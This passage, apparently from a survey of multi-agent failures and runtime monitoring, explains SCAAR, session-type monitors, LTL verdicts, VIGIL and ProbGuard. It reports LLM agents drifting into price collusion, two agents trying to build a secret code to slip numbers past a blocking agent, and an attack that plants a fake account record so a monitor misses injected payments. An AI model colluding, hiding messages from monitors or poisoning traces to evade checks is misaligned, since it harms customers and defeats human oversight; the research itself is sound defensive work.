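Better information would often have helped in the cases so far. But sometimes every agent understands the situation and the group still ends up with a bad outcome, because no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone.

One experiment by Huang and colleagues has this structure exactly. Five agents share a server with a capacity of 20 units of computing power, and each may request between 2 and 8 units. If the total request X is 20 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. If X is higher, the server cuts every request, and an agent that asked for x receives

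x · (20/X)²

If all five agents ask for 4 units, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 instead, X is 24, so that agent gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets 2, but an agent that goes back to asking for 4 gets 1.2. Asking for 8 is the best choice whatever the others do, so five agents that each maximise their own share end up with half of what they would get if they all asked for 4.

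Huang and colleagues tried three versions of the instructions. The first put the agent's own output first, the second put avoiding overload first, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. The second and third versions reduced the losses, but overload persisted in all three. Agents that reliably followed the second version should have avoided overload, so self-interest is only part of the explanation. The agents also had to work out who should cut back, and some never did.

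In a similar way, prices can settle at a level that hurts customers. In another experiment, three sellers with a unit cost of 10 set prices over ten rounds, and the cheapest won each sale. They could send each other short messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion if prices climbed steadily or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also recommended long-term returns, and in three of five when they added a patient personality. The experiment shows that such agents can arrive at high prices without being told to cooperate. With so few runs, however, the difference between none and three could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show what makes high prices likely.

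Real markets provide better evidence, though for simpler software. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in places with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no channel for communicating and only had to react to each other's prices.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether two agents could develop a secret code to get a number past a third agent that blocked numerical messages. The two agents failed in all ten runs. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the model was GPT-4o mini, which is small and old.

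### Testing the assembled system

If safe agents can make an unsafe system, developers should test the whole system. Reid and colleagues recommend testing all the agents together, in the configuration the organisation will deploy and with the infrastructure they use. The test should run for many rounds in a controlled environment, because these failures take time to develop and a question-and-answer test will not reveal them. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more as confidence grows. Testers should also introduce faults deliberately by making an agent unavailable, delaying a reply, corrupting an intermediate result, or making two tools contradict each other. They can then measure whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

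Such a test could easily find the backlog if the testers used the right number of agents, ran it long enough, and had a reason to measure the queue. With one A agent, the queue never grows, however long the test runs. With two A agents sending at full speed, the queue holds 5 messages after ten seconds, which looks insignificant, and 150 after five minutes.

In a larger system these conditions are harder to meet. Reid and colleagues point out that even the boundary of the system can be unclear when its membership changes. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, and testers can't try them all. Agents also adapt to one another, so a test result may describe behaviour they have since abandoned.

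Some of the agents may belong to other organisations, which can keep their designs and logs private. Standard protocols let such agents connect, but Sifakis (2026) observes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that being able to communicate does not make their interactions reliable. Reid and colleagues propose that organisations commit to joint tests in the agreements that govern a shared platform. This is sensible where an agreement exists, but it does not help with agents on the open internet that no agreement covers.

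Chance is a further difficulty, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Paliskara and colleagues normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. A failure that occurs in one run out of fifty will not appear in 20 runs about two times out of three. Running 74 of their scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, so more repetitions are expensive, although falling prices will help.

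### Whether "emergent" only means "not specified"

If the customer had written a law that B's queue must never exceed 60 messages, the backlog would be an ordinary violation, and calling it emergent would add nothing. One can say the same of many examples in this field, and a sceptic might conclude that failures are called emergent only because somebody forgot to write down the requirement they violate.

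The sceptic is largely right about the word "emergent". Under Altmann and colleagues' definition, whether behaviour counts as emergent depends on the specification as well as the system, and they attribute both of their grid-world failures to insufficient specification. But their account assumes that the designer knows the global specification perfectly. In the doorway world, it was clear from the start that both agents should reach their targets in as few steps as possible. The problem arose in translating that goal into instructions for each agent. "Not specified" can therefore mean either that nobody stated what the system as a whole should do, or that somebody did but the agents' own rules don't guarantee it.

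Monitoring helps most with the second problem, because a monitor can check the global requirement directly, while the agents' designers have to break it into local rules. A monitor checking a law about B's queue would report a violation after two minutes, whether the cause was a second A, a slow network or something nobody had thought of. The customer could have written that law without knowing how the backlog would arise.

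Laws about outcomes also have drawbacks. They detect trouble only after it has started, and they don't identify which agent should change. The long queue is B's, for example, but B has done nothing wrong. Many of these laws are cross-agent laws, which are harder to check. Someone also has to turn a vague goal into a definite limit. Huang and colleagues set the threshold for persistently high prices at 15, so sellers who held steady at 14, still 40% above cost, would have passed.

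A monitor that checks laws cannot check a requirement that nobody has stated. Altmann and colleagues mention anomaly detection as a partial answer. It compares behaviour with what was normal during training, and could reveal, for example, agents that the developers never modelled. But unusual behaviour is not necessarily harmful. Such a detector would raise the alarm when the customer switched on the second A, even if B had plenty of spare capacity that day.

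## Building an agent that checks its own behaviour

Once the customer has decided that A must not send B more than one message per second, a programmer could implement the rule by hand, finding every place where A sends a message and adding code that checks how long ago the previous one was sent. Chopinaud and colleagues considered this slow and error-prone, especially with several agents, because the checks end up scattered throughout many programs. They designed SCAAR (Self-Controlled Autonomous Agent geneRator), which takes an ordinary agent program and a set of laws and automatically produces an agent that checks whether it is obeying the laws.

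Each law in SCAAR concerns only a few kinds of event, so a small model of those events is enough. Chopinaud and colleagues thought it infeasible to model everything the agents might do in a whole multiagent system, partly because of the number of states.

Several people provide the generator's inputs. In the table, "agent model" means the general design that the agents share, such as BDI.

| Who | What they provide |
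|---|---|
| Designer of the agent model | General concepts, such as sending a message, and "hooks" that connect them to program code |
| Customer | The laws, in ordinary language |
| Application developer | Concepts specific to the application, the agents' programs, and a regulation strategy for each law |
| Expert | A translation of the laws into SCAAR's law language |

### Writing the law

The customer talks about agents and messages, while A's program consists of functions and variables. SCAAR connects the two with an ontology, a shared list of concepts. Its three categories are agents, their features (such as goals and knowledge), and their actions (such as sending a message or creating another agent). Designers can add narrower concepts. In the three-agent system, the creation law depends on whether a C is free, so they add "state", a kind of knowledge with the value "available" or "not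 available".

A law has two or three parts. The first names the agents concerned, and the second states what they must or must not do. The third part, which is optional, gives the conditions under which the law applies. In slightly tidied notation, the rate law becomes:

- Agents concerned: every agent a of type A and every agent b of type B
- Assertion: FORBIDDEN (a sends b a message)
- Conditions: AFTER (a sends b a message), BEFORE (1 second)

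This translation is more specific than the customer's sentence. It requires a gap of at least one second between messages, so messages at 0.9 and 1.1 seconds break the law even though they fall in different seconds on the clock. It also applies to each pair of agents separately, so if the customer adds a second B, A may send one message per second to each of them. The customer may have meant something else, so the expert should ask.

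### From the law to logic

FORBIDDEN and OBLIGED are deontic operators, which express what must or must not happen. Deontic logic separates them from statements about what does happen, because people and programs can break rules. "A must not send a message now" and "A is sending a message now" can both be true, and a monitor is meant to detect that combination.

SCAAR uses dynamic deontic logic, a version by J.-J. Meyer that can also express the order of events. An event in square brackets means "after this event", so [e]φ means that φ holds once e has happened. Meyer defines F(e), "e is forbidden", as [e]V, where V stands for a state of violation. The prohibition does not make e impossible. It only says that the system is in violation if e happens. The generator translates the law language using fixed correspondences, including these:

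| Law language | Logic | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| FORBIDDEN (e) | F(e) | e must not happen |
| OBLIGED (e) | O(e) | e must happen |
| FORBIDDEN (e₂) AFTER (e₁) | [e₁]F(e₂) | Once e₁ has happened, e₂ must not happen |
| FORBIDDEN (e₁) THEN (e₂) | F(e₁ ; e₂) | e₁ followed by e₂ must not happen |
| FORBIDDEN (e) IF (s) | s ⊃ F(e) | If s is the case, e must not happen |

The creation law follows the pattern in the last row, with "a C is available" as s. The rate law follows the third row, with a time limit added:

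[send(a, b, m₁)] F(send(a, b, m₂)) [time(1)]

In words, after a has sent b a message m₁, it must not send b another message m₂ until one second has passed.

### From logic to a Petri net

A program cannot run a formula directly, so the generator turns the formula into a Petri net, a kind of diagram that a program can execute step by step. A Petri net has places, usually drawn as circles, and transitions, usually drawn as bars. Arrows lead from places to transitions and from transitions to places. Places can hold tokens, whose positions represent the current state.

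A transition can fire when every place with an arrow to it holds a token. Firing removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place that the transition's arrows lead to. In a net for a ticket barrier, for example, the transition "open" might need one token in "ticket inserted" and another in "barrier closed". Firing it removes both tokens and adds one to "barrier open".

Representing laws requires two additions to this basic scheme. The first is the inhibitor arc, which can represent a prohibition by preventing a transition from firing while a certain place holds a token. SCAAR uses a more general version that blocks a transition only when several places all hold tokens. The second is timing, which allows a net to move tokens after a set delay.

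The generator splits the formula into elementary expressions, takes a small ready-made net for each, and joins them together. One part of the finished net represents the law's conditions and the other represents what the law forbids or requires. In the rate law, both parts concern messages from a to b, so a simplified net needs only one place and two transitions:

- The place "recent" holds a token if a has sent b a message within the last second.
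- The transition "send" corresponds to a message from a to b. It puts a token in "recent", and an inhibitor arc blocks it if "recent" already holds one.
- The transition "timeout" removes the token one second after it arrived.

Suppose A sends B messages at 0.0, 1.2 and 1.7 seconds.

| Time (s) | Event | "Recent" before the event | What the net does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | A sends a message | Empty | "Send" fires and adds a token |
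| 1.0 | One second has passed | Token | "Timeout" removes the token |
| 1.2 | A sends a message | Empty | "Send" fires and adds a token |
| 1.7 | A sends a message | Token | "Send" cannot fire: the law is violated |

The third message comes half a second after the second, while the token is still in "recent". The net does not allow a message in that state, so the monitor reports a violation. Felicíssimo, Chopinaud and Briot describe the procedure in *Contextualizing Normative Open Multi-Agent Systems*. For each event, the monitor finds the nets with a matching transition and tries to fire it. If the transition can fire, the agent carries on; otherwise, the monitor raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the normal course of a program.

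The net's next step should depend on whether the third message went out. If the monitor stopped it, A's last message to B left at 1.2 seconds, so another at 2.5 seconds is legal. If the monitor only recorded the violation, A's last message left at 1.7 seconds, so a message at 2.5 seconds breaks the law again. The simplified net would miss this second violation because its token disappears at 2.2 seconds. A net that only detects violations has to restart the clock after every message, including illegal ones.

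### Connecting the net to the program

The "send" transition must correspond to something in A's program. In Chopinaud and colleagues' example, the agents' programs are written in Prolog and send messages through the procedure sendMessage. The hook for "sending a message" contains the procedure's name and specifies that its first argument is the message and its second is the receiver. A hook for received messages identifies where the program stores an incoming message and which procedures extract its content and sender.

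The generator lists the events mentioned in the laws, looks up the hook for each one, and inserts a probe, called a control point, before or after the corresponding code. The technique comes from aspect-oriented programming, in which a tool adds code for a general purpose, such as logging, throughout a program.

Automatic insertion finds every use of sendMessage, including those a programmer might overlook, but it finds only what the hooks describe. If a developer later lets A pass problems to B through a shared file and nobody adds a hook for it, A could send ten problems a second without the monitor reporting a violation.

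Felicíssimo and colleagues explain that a monitor can block an action if the control point comes before it, but can only detect the violation if the control point comes after. In both cases, the agent has already chosen its action when the check runs. For example, at a control point before the call to sendMessage, A has already decided to send the message, but B has not received it.

The finished agent has two parts. The behaviour part contains the original program with its control points, plus the developer's regulation strategies. The control part contains the Petri nets and the procedure that runs them. Chopinaud based this design on M. Diaz's observer technique, which runs a program alongside a model of a required property and compares the two. In an ordinary observer, a mismatch means the program has failed the check. SCAAR also sends the result back to the agent so it can respond.

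At 1.7 seconds, A's program reaches the call to sendMessage, and the control point reports the event to the control part. The control part tries to fire "send" and fails. It reports the violation to the behaviour part, which starts the developer's strategy for the rate law. If the control point comes before the call, a simple strategy would be to hold the message for another half second and then send it.

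### What SCAAR achieves and what it leaves to people

When an expert writes the laws separately from the program, two people interpret the customer's requirement. The developer might build A to send at most one message in each clock second, while the expert requires a one-second gap between messages. The monitor would reveal this disagreement the first time A sent messages at 0.9 and 1.1 seconds. If the developer had written both the program and the check, both could have contained the same misunderstanding. Separate laws are also easier to reuse. The rate law can apply to agents built on a different model if someone provides suitable hooks and the generator can handle their programming language.

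Because the check does not depend on how the agent reached its decision, it works even when the agent's reasoning is faulty. However, an agent that ignores the laws while planning may repeatedly choose the same forbidden action, so developers still have to design the agents to obey the laws.

SCAAR automates detection much more than regulation. The developer has to write a strategy for each law without knowing the circumstances in which an agent will break it. A strategy that delays a message is easy to write, but the sequence law is harder to handle because C cannot undo the receipt of a stray message. C could discard what it has received and ask B to start again, but then B also needs a way to handle that request.

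*Contextual Norm Enforcement*, a thesis chapter from the Brazilian university PUC-Rio, compares SCAAR with MOSES, a system that controls agents from outside. Both receive their rules from DynaCROM, a program that works out which rules apply to an agent in its current location and role. In the chapter's example, a manufacturer in Missouri asks a supplier in Japan for the price of 100 computers. The supplier tries to quote 8 million yen, although the rules require US dollars.

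With MOSES, a separate "police agent" intercepts the quotation and returns an error. With SCAAR, the supplier's own control part stops the message before it leaves. The supplier then quotes $80,000 but leaves out Missouri's 6.25% tax, and both systems stop the quotation again. SCAAR can also apply a rule directly to the price calculation, which happens inside the agent without any message.

The currency rule also shows that an obligation can require less than its wording suggests. It obliges an agent to pay in dollars, but its Petri net only blocks payments in other currencies, so an agent that never pays does not break the rule.

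None of this measures how well SCAAR works. The workshop paper by Chopinaud and colleagues applies the method to the three laws but does not report how much the checks slow an agent down, how many violations they miss, or how often a strategy solves the problem. The abstract of Chopinaud's thesis describes a method, a framework and a generator written in Prolog, but mentions no test results. Felicíssimo and colleagues expected SCAAR to perform better than MOSES for their purposes, but gave no measurements and were still connecting SCAAR to DynaCROM. These sources explain in detail how to build a self-monitoring agent but provide very little evidence about how much safer it would be.

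### Monitors generated from a protocol

*Automatic Generation of Self-Monitoring MASs from Multiparty Global Session Types in Jason* (Ancona, Drossopoulou and Mascardi, 2012) starts from a description of a whole conversation instead of separate laws. This description, called a global session type, specifies every permitted sequence of messages between the participants. It can put messages in sequence, offer a choice between continuations, or allow two sequences to run in parallel. A type can also refer to itself, which creates a loop.

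Their example has a seller s, a broker b and a client c. The seller tells the broker about an item. The broker and the client can then exchange any number of offers and counter-offers, after which the broker tells both of the others how the negotiation ended. Using P for the whole protocol and L for everything after the first message, one can write

P = (s→b: item) ; L

L = [(b→c: offer) ; (c→b: counter) ; L] or [(b→s: final) ∥ (b→c: result)]

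The semicolon means "followed by", and ∥ means that the two messages can come in either order.

The monitor tracks the remaining part of the protocol, which is L after the seller's message. If the broker then makes an offer, the only permitted next message is a counter-offer from the client. The monitor also checks the content of messages. For example, an offer must contain an item name and a whole number.

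SCAAR accepts anything that no law forbids, while the session-type monitor rejects any message that the protocol does not allow. The session-type monitor is therefore better at catching mistakes that nobody foresaw, as long as they appear in messages. But it cannot check the creation law unless B announces each creation in a message.

Ancona and colleagues built their system in Jason, a programming language for BDI agents. A separate agent does the monitoring, so the system as a whole monitors itself but its individual agents do not. Each of the other agents needs two changes: it must describe a message to the monitor instead of sending it directly, and it needs a new plan that sends the message once the monitor has approved it. Each message therefore requires two others, a request and an approval.

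If a message is not permitted, the monitor withholds its approval, prints an error and enters a failure state. The monitor then rejects every message, so one mistake by the client also stops the broker and the seller. This is reasonable for testing agents during development, which was the main purpose of Ancona and colleagues. It would be a drastic way to regulate a system already in use, and they planned a later version that could select a permitted message instead.

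They list five test runs. In two of them the agents were correct, and the negotiation ended once with a deal and once without. In the other three, the researchers introduced a bug:

- The client answered an offer with another offer instead of a counter-offer.
- The client contacted the broker before the seller had announced an item.
- The broker had no plan for responding to counter-offers.

The monitor reported a protocol error for the first two bugs. For the third, it reported a lack of progress, which it does when no message arrives for four seconds. Ancona and colleagues also tried other prices and other communication errors, and got the expected result each time. This is better evidence than the SCAAR papers offer, but the protocol was small and the researchers chose the faults themselves. They had not finished the program to generate the monitored system automatically, and they did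 not measure how much the extra messages slowed the agents.

The monitor can also raise false alarms when a protocol is ambiguous. Suppose Alice and Bob have two parallel exchanges. In one, Alice sends "ping" and Bob replies "pong". In the other, Alice sends "ping" and then "bye". When the first "ping" arrives, the monitor has to pick which exchange it belongs to. If it picks the ping-pong exchange and Alice then sends "bye", it reports an error although she has followed the protocol. It could avoid this by storing all the messages and going back to try the other exchange, but that would make the check much less efficient.

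A central monitor is also impractical when agents cannot always reach it. Two of SCAAR's creators, El Fallah Seghrouchni and Taillibert, later worked on this problem with Ancona, Briola and colleagues from the session-type group. Their paper, *Efficient Verification of MASs with Projections*, describes drones that protect a convoy carrying food through a hostile country. A drone flying near the ground would have to climb to contact a distant control centre, and it can't do that for every message. The paper's proposal is to divide the protocol among local monitors.

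*Global Protocols as First Class Entities for Self-Adaptive Agents*, by Ancona, Briola and colleagues, describes agents that derive their own part from a global protocol, follow it, and can switch to another protocol while running. This makes a mismatch between the protocol and the program less likely. But the two are no longer separate interpretations that can be checked against each other, so a mistake in the protocol goes directly into the agents' behaviour.

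### Checking messages without changing the agents

*RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) monitors agents without changing their programs. It works with JaCaMo, which combines Jason with tools for programming the agents' environment and organisation. A component called a sniffer observes all messages between agents. An adapter converts each message into a standard format and sends it to an external monitor, which checks it against formal properties. If a message violates a property, the adapter can inform a special agent, which warns the agents involved. Those agents can then start a recovery procedure if the developer has written one.

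This arrangement avoids the extra requests and approvals of the 2012 design and lets developers replace the monitor. However, the agents receive a warning about a violation only after one of them has sent the message. Like the session-type monitor, the system checks only messages, although Engelmann and colleagues hoped to extend it to the agents' internal states.

They tried it in a system that helps hospital staff assign patients to beds. A user talks to a chatbot, which passes requests to an assistant agent. Other agents check whether a proposed allocation is valid, suggest better ones and look up information in a database.

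The first property in the case study concerns the user. After the assistant returns the result of a validation, the user must deal with it before changing the subject, for example by accepting the allocation, declining it or asking for an optimised one. A generator cannot add control points to the user's behaviour, but a monitor that reads messages can check the user's side of the conversation too. If the user changes the subject too early, the monitor cannot make them return to it, so the agents have to decide how to respond.

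The second property requires an agent to answer a question before the conversation moves on:

(question(x, y) ; answer(y, x))\*

The asterisk means that the pattern can repeat any number of times. When an agent asks a question, x takes that agent's name and y takes the name of the agent it asked. The next message must be an answer from y to x. Because x and y can stand for any agents, the developers don't have to change the property when they add a new agent.

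The case study shows that developers can write both properties in a formal language and connect the monitor to a realistic application. Engelmann and colleagues call the results promising but preliminary. They do not report how long the checks took, how many violations the monitor found or how often it raised a false alarm.

The second property seems likely to cause false alarms. Suppose the user asks the assistant to validate an allocation, and the assistant has to consult the validator before it can answer. The next message is then a question to the validator, not an answer to the user. If the property is applied strictly to all messages in the system, this counts as a violation, even though the assistant is doing what the developers intended. To allow it, the monitor would have to track each pair's conversation separately.

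## What a monitor can conclude while the system is still running

Suppose a user asks an agent a question and has no answer after ten seconds. A monitor that checks whether agents answer questions has to report something, even though the answer may arrive just after its trace ends. Some laws allow a definite verdict at that point, while others can leave the monitor waiting forever. This depends on how the law is worded, so whoever writes it can find out in advance which kind it is.

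### Laws in temporal logic

Researchers usually write such laws in linear temporal logic (LTL), which treats a run as an endless sequence of steps. At each step, a basic statement such as "B creates an agent" is either true or false. Formulas combine these statements using connectives such as "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), along with four operators for time.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next step |
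| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that |

The creation law becomes G(create → ¬free), where "free" means that another C is free. The sequence law needs the operator X. If each step is a message that C receives, G(wait → X identify) requires the identification to come immediately after the waiting time. Plain LTL cannot express the rate law because LTL's steps have no fixed length, but timed versions of LTL can.

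### Three verdicts

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite run, and a monitor only ever has the beginning of one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore define the verdict by considering every way in which the trace could continue. Given the trace so far, a law is

- satisfied, if every possible continuation obeys it;
- violated, if no possible continuation obeys it;
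- not yet known, in all other cases.

They argue that having only two verdicts would be misleading, because "no violation so far" could mean either that the law can no longer be broken or that the next step may break it.

Under this definition, a monitor has to report a violation as soon as it becomes unavoidable. Suppose A must eventually send a sign-off message and must send nothing after an error. If an error occurs before the sign-off, the monitor must give the verdict "violated" at once. A has not yet broken either requirement, but no continuation can meet both.

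Bauer and colleagues illustrate their method with a C++ program that must not start a thread until it has finished initialising. The same law for agent B is ¬create U ready, which means B must not create an agent until B is ready. The monitor has three states, one for each verdict.

| Current verdict | What happens | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | Neither event | Not yet known |
| Not yet known | B becomes ready | Satisfied |
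| Not yet known | B creates an agent before it is ready | Violated |
| Satisfied or violated | Anything | No change |

Software can generate this monitor from the formula. It first builds two automata, one that accepts exactly the infinite runs that satisfy the law and one that accepts exactly those that violate it. In each, it discards the states from which no infinite run would be accepted. The monitor then feeds every event to both automata. If B creates an agent too early, the first automaton has no state to move to, so the law is violated. If B becomes ready first, the second automaton has no state to move to, so the law is satisfied. While both can still move, the verdict is "not yet known". Finally, the software combines the two automata into one machine and merges equivalent states, which in this example reduces four states to three.

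A monitor can also work by rewriting the law's formula after each event so that it contains only what remains to be obeyed. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) gives a computer-checked proof that this technique produces the right verdicts. The session-type monitor rewrites its protocol in much the same way.

### Laws that never get a verdict

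A safety law requires that something bad never happens. Any run that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which no continuation can satisfy the law. A liveness law requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite trace can still continue in a way that satisfies it, so a monitor can never report that a liveness law has been violated.

| Law | Can the monitor report "violated"? | Can it report "satisfied"? |
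|---|---|---|
| B never creates a C while another is free | Yes | No |
| B creates no agent until it is ready | Yes | Yes |
| B eventually answers this request | No | Yes |
| B eventually answers every request | No | No |
| B answers every request within five seconds | Yes | No |

Suppose the law G(request → F answer) requires B to eventually answer every request. A sends B a request at noon, and an hour later B has not replied. The monitor cannot report a violation, because B might still reply. If B does reply, the monitor cannot report that the law is satisfied, because B might ignore a later request. The same argument applies to every finite trace, so the verdict stays "not yet known" for as long as the system runs.

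With a five-second limit on answers, the monitor can report a violation just after 12:00:05 if a request sent at 12:00:00 has not been answered. A later answer does not change that verdict. The monitor still cannot report "satisfied" while the system keeps running, because a future answer could be late.

If B hangs forever, neither becoming ready nor creating an agent, it breaks the readiness law, because p U q requires q to happen at some point. But the monitor never reports this kind of violation, because no finite trace can prove that B will hang forever.

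Bauer and colleagues call a law monitorable if a definite verdict remains possible whatever has happened so far. They generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from specifications that engineers had written for real systems. For 43 of them, the monitor was a single state with the verdict "not yet known". Such formulas can be useful in model checking, which considers infinite runs, but a monitor can never reach a definite verdict on them. The other 54 monitors were small, with about as many states as the formula had symbols, although the worst case is far larger.

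Researchers do not all define monitorability this way. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) describes a classic definition that covers only safety laws. The broader definition is easy to misread because it counts "B eventually answers this request" as monitorable, even though the monitor can only confirm an answer and can never report that B has failed to give one. For a critical application, it is better to ask whether every violation would show up in a finite trace.

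### Writing laws that a monitor can check

The simplest remedy is to put a deadline on every obligation. This changes the law, because an answer after six seconds was acceptable before and is now a violation. The monitor reports harmless delays if the deadline is too short and raises the alarm late if it is too long.

The monitor also needs a timer, because B's failure to answer may produce no event, and a monitor that runs only when an event arrives will not detect it. Counting events instead of seconds causes other problems. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* gives the example of a law that requires an approval within the last six events. If someone configures the monitor to ignore routine diagnostic events, an old approval appears more recent, and the monitor may accept it.

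Another remedy is to give the law an end point. A monitor can reach a definite verdict on "B answers every request before the session closes" when the session closes. This suits agents that work on separate tasks, but the verdict may come too late to help the user who was waiting.

A monitor can also reach a verdict on a law earlier if it has a model of the system. The three-valued definition considers every continuation, including some that the system could never produce. Bollig describes monitors that consider only the continuations the model allows. Suppose the law is that no error ever occurs, and the model shows that errors are impossible once the system has entered a certain mode. The monitor can then report "satisfied" as soon as the system enters it, even though the system will run forever. If the model is inaccurate, this verdict may be wrong.

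### Laws about data and earlier events

The formulas so far use a fixed list of yes-or-no statements, but many laws for language-model agents concern particular files, people or values that nobody can list in advance. For example, an agent may have to check a file before using it, and checking a different file does not count.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built VIGIL, a monitor for such laws. It works with skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of job. Skills often contain rules in ordinary language, and VIGIL uses a language model to translate these rules into a formal language. Deterministic software does the rest of the check.

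In one of their examples, an agent processes video from a moving car to find pedestrians and other vehicles. It first estimates the camera's own motion, then uses that estimate to pick out the objects that are moving independently. The rule is that the agent must validate the estimate before using it. In logical form,

G(use(x) → there was an earlier validate(x))

where x must stand for the same item in both places. The agent in the example validates its final output but not the motion estimate, so it breaks the rule even though each step looks normal.

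VIGIL turns each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a success or error status, and part of the output. When the agent is about to act, VIGIL adds the pending action to the trace and converts the trace into a list of facts. It then checks these facts against the rule with a satisfiability solver, which determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If the facts contradict the rule, the agent is about to break it. The solver also identifies a smallest set of conflicting conditions, which can be traced back to the offending action. VIGIL checks prohibitions and preconditions for violations immediately, but checks obligations about later steps only when the run ends.

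Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with three other systems on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. Two of these systems, AgentSpec and Progent, check each action as the agent proposes it. The third, the language model Claude Opus 4.6, read the whole trace before judging it.

| System | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (in 80 harmless runs) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
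| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |

VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers removed the arguments from the events, so that the record showed which actions the agent took but not what it acted on, VIGIL detected only 63.9%. The researchers had selected runs with an enforceable rule that mattered to the task, which favors VIGIL. On two other benchmarks, where a single action is usually enough to identify the violation, VIGIL was barely better than the next best system.

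Processing took 4.38 seconds per run on average. Translating the rules took 4.05 seconds of this, and developers can store and reuse the translation. The logical check took 0.27 seconds.

Translation also caused false alarms. One skill had a rule about changing calendar entries in bulk, but the language model left out "bulk" when translating it. The solver applied the mistranslated rule correctly, so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

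### Estimating the risk of a violation

A monitor's verdict of "not yet known" covers very different situations. A car approaching a red light has not yet broken the law whether it is braking or accelerating, but it is more likely to run the light if it is accelerating. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely a violation is, so that a monitor can give a warning while there is still time to act.

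The method starts by describing each situation with a few true-or-false statements, such as "the light is red" and "the car has stopped". Each combination of true and false values is a state. The software counts how often the system moves from one state to another in recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. For example, 31 of a household robot's 184 recorded transitions from "in the kitchen with the stove off" led to "stove on", which gives a probability of about 17%.

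For laws with a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state. Take the five-second law, and suppose that B answers a waiting request with probability 0.3 in each second. With k seconds left, the probability that B misses the deadline is

0.7ᵏ

The estimated probability that the request will miss its deadline is 17% at the start, 34% with three seconds left and 70% with one second left. The user sets a threshold for the probability of staying safe, and the monitor gives a warning when the estimate falls below it. With a threshold of 70%, the warning for this request comes three seconds before the deadline, when the probability of staying safe is 66%.

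Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard in seven driving-simulator scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. It gave a warning beforehand in all seven. They also measured false alarms in scenarios that ended safely.

| Threshold | Shortest warning (s) | Median warning (s) | Longest warning (s) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 6.22 | 15.84 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 9.33 | 23.02 | 75% |
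| 0.7 | 0.77 | 15.84 | 38.66 | 100% |

A warning can be correct even if no crash follows, since a car with a 60% chance of crashing gets through safely four times in ten. But an alarm that also sounds in every safe scenario doesn't help the driver distinguish danger from safety, so the 38.66 seconds have no practical value. Only the threshold of 0.3 looks usable, but three of its seven warnings came less than a second ahead, and the calculation takes about a tenth of a second.

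The estimates also rest on little data. Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per scenario. To be 95% confident that an estimated probability is within 0.1 of the model's true value, they would have needed between 185 and 1,016 runs in the driving scenarios. More runs would not help if the states leave out something important. For example, if B becomes slower after each failure but the state does not include the number of failures, the model makes the same predictions for B however many times B has failed.

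### What the trace has to contain

A law that refers to approvals is useful only if the trace records them. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes. They used recorded runs from existing security benchmarks, rather than running agents themselves, and checked them with MonPoly, a monitor for a temporal logic that can also handle data and time limits.

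In the AgentDojo benchmark, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. The STAC benchmark consists of attacks that build up through harmless-looking steps. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general laws, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying money, sending data out, or operating a device or changing its settings.

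MonPoly reported a violation in 347 of 483 STAC attacks (71.8%), 1,354 of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o (70.1%), and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Two independently developed or formally verified monitors flagged the same number of STAC attacks, so a fault in MonPoly probably did not cause the errors.

The main problem was that the traces contained almost no approvals, with none in 6,899 AgentDojo runs and only six in the 483 STAC runs. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore in effect banned all payments, and a simple list of forbidden words would have given the same results. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, which often require a payment, the laws flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs.

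Better record-keeping alone would not supply the missing approvals in AgentDojo, because the user sends a single message at the start and cannot approve anything later. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks whose rules require confirmation, the user gave permission before the agent made a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs.

Where the traces held more information, more precise laws did help. For example, an agent might read its inbox, look up past transactions and then send money either to a supplier in the transaction history or to an account number that appears only in an email. The payment itself looks the same in both cases, but a law can forbid payments to recipients who do not appear in earlier account data. Compared with the general law on payments, this law reduced false alarms on banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70%. The comparison included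 only 25 harmless banking runs, but the result was similar when the researchers pooled 700 runs from many models.

This law depends on a trustworthy trace, but an attacker can write to part of the trace. When the researchers planted one line that looked like an account record, the monitor accepted the attacker as a known recipient in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the law to use only the results of lookups the agent had actually made. The planted line then no longer worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat the monitor.

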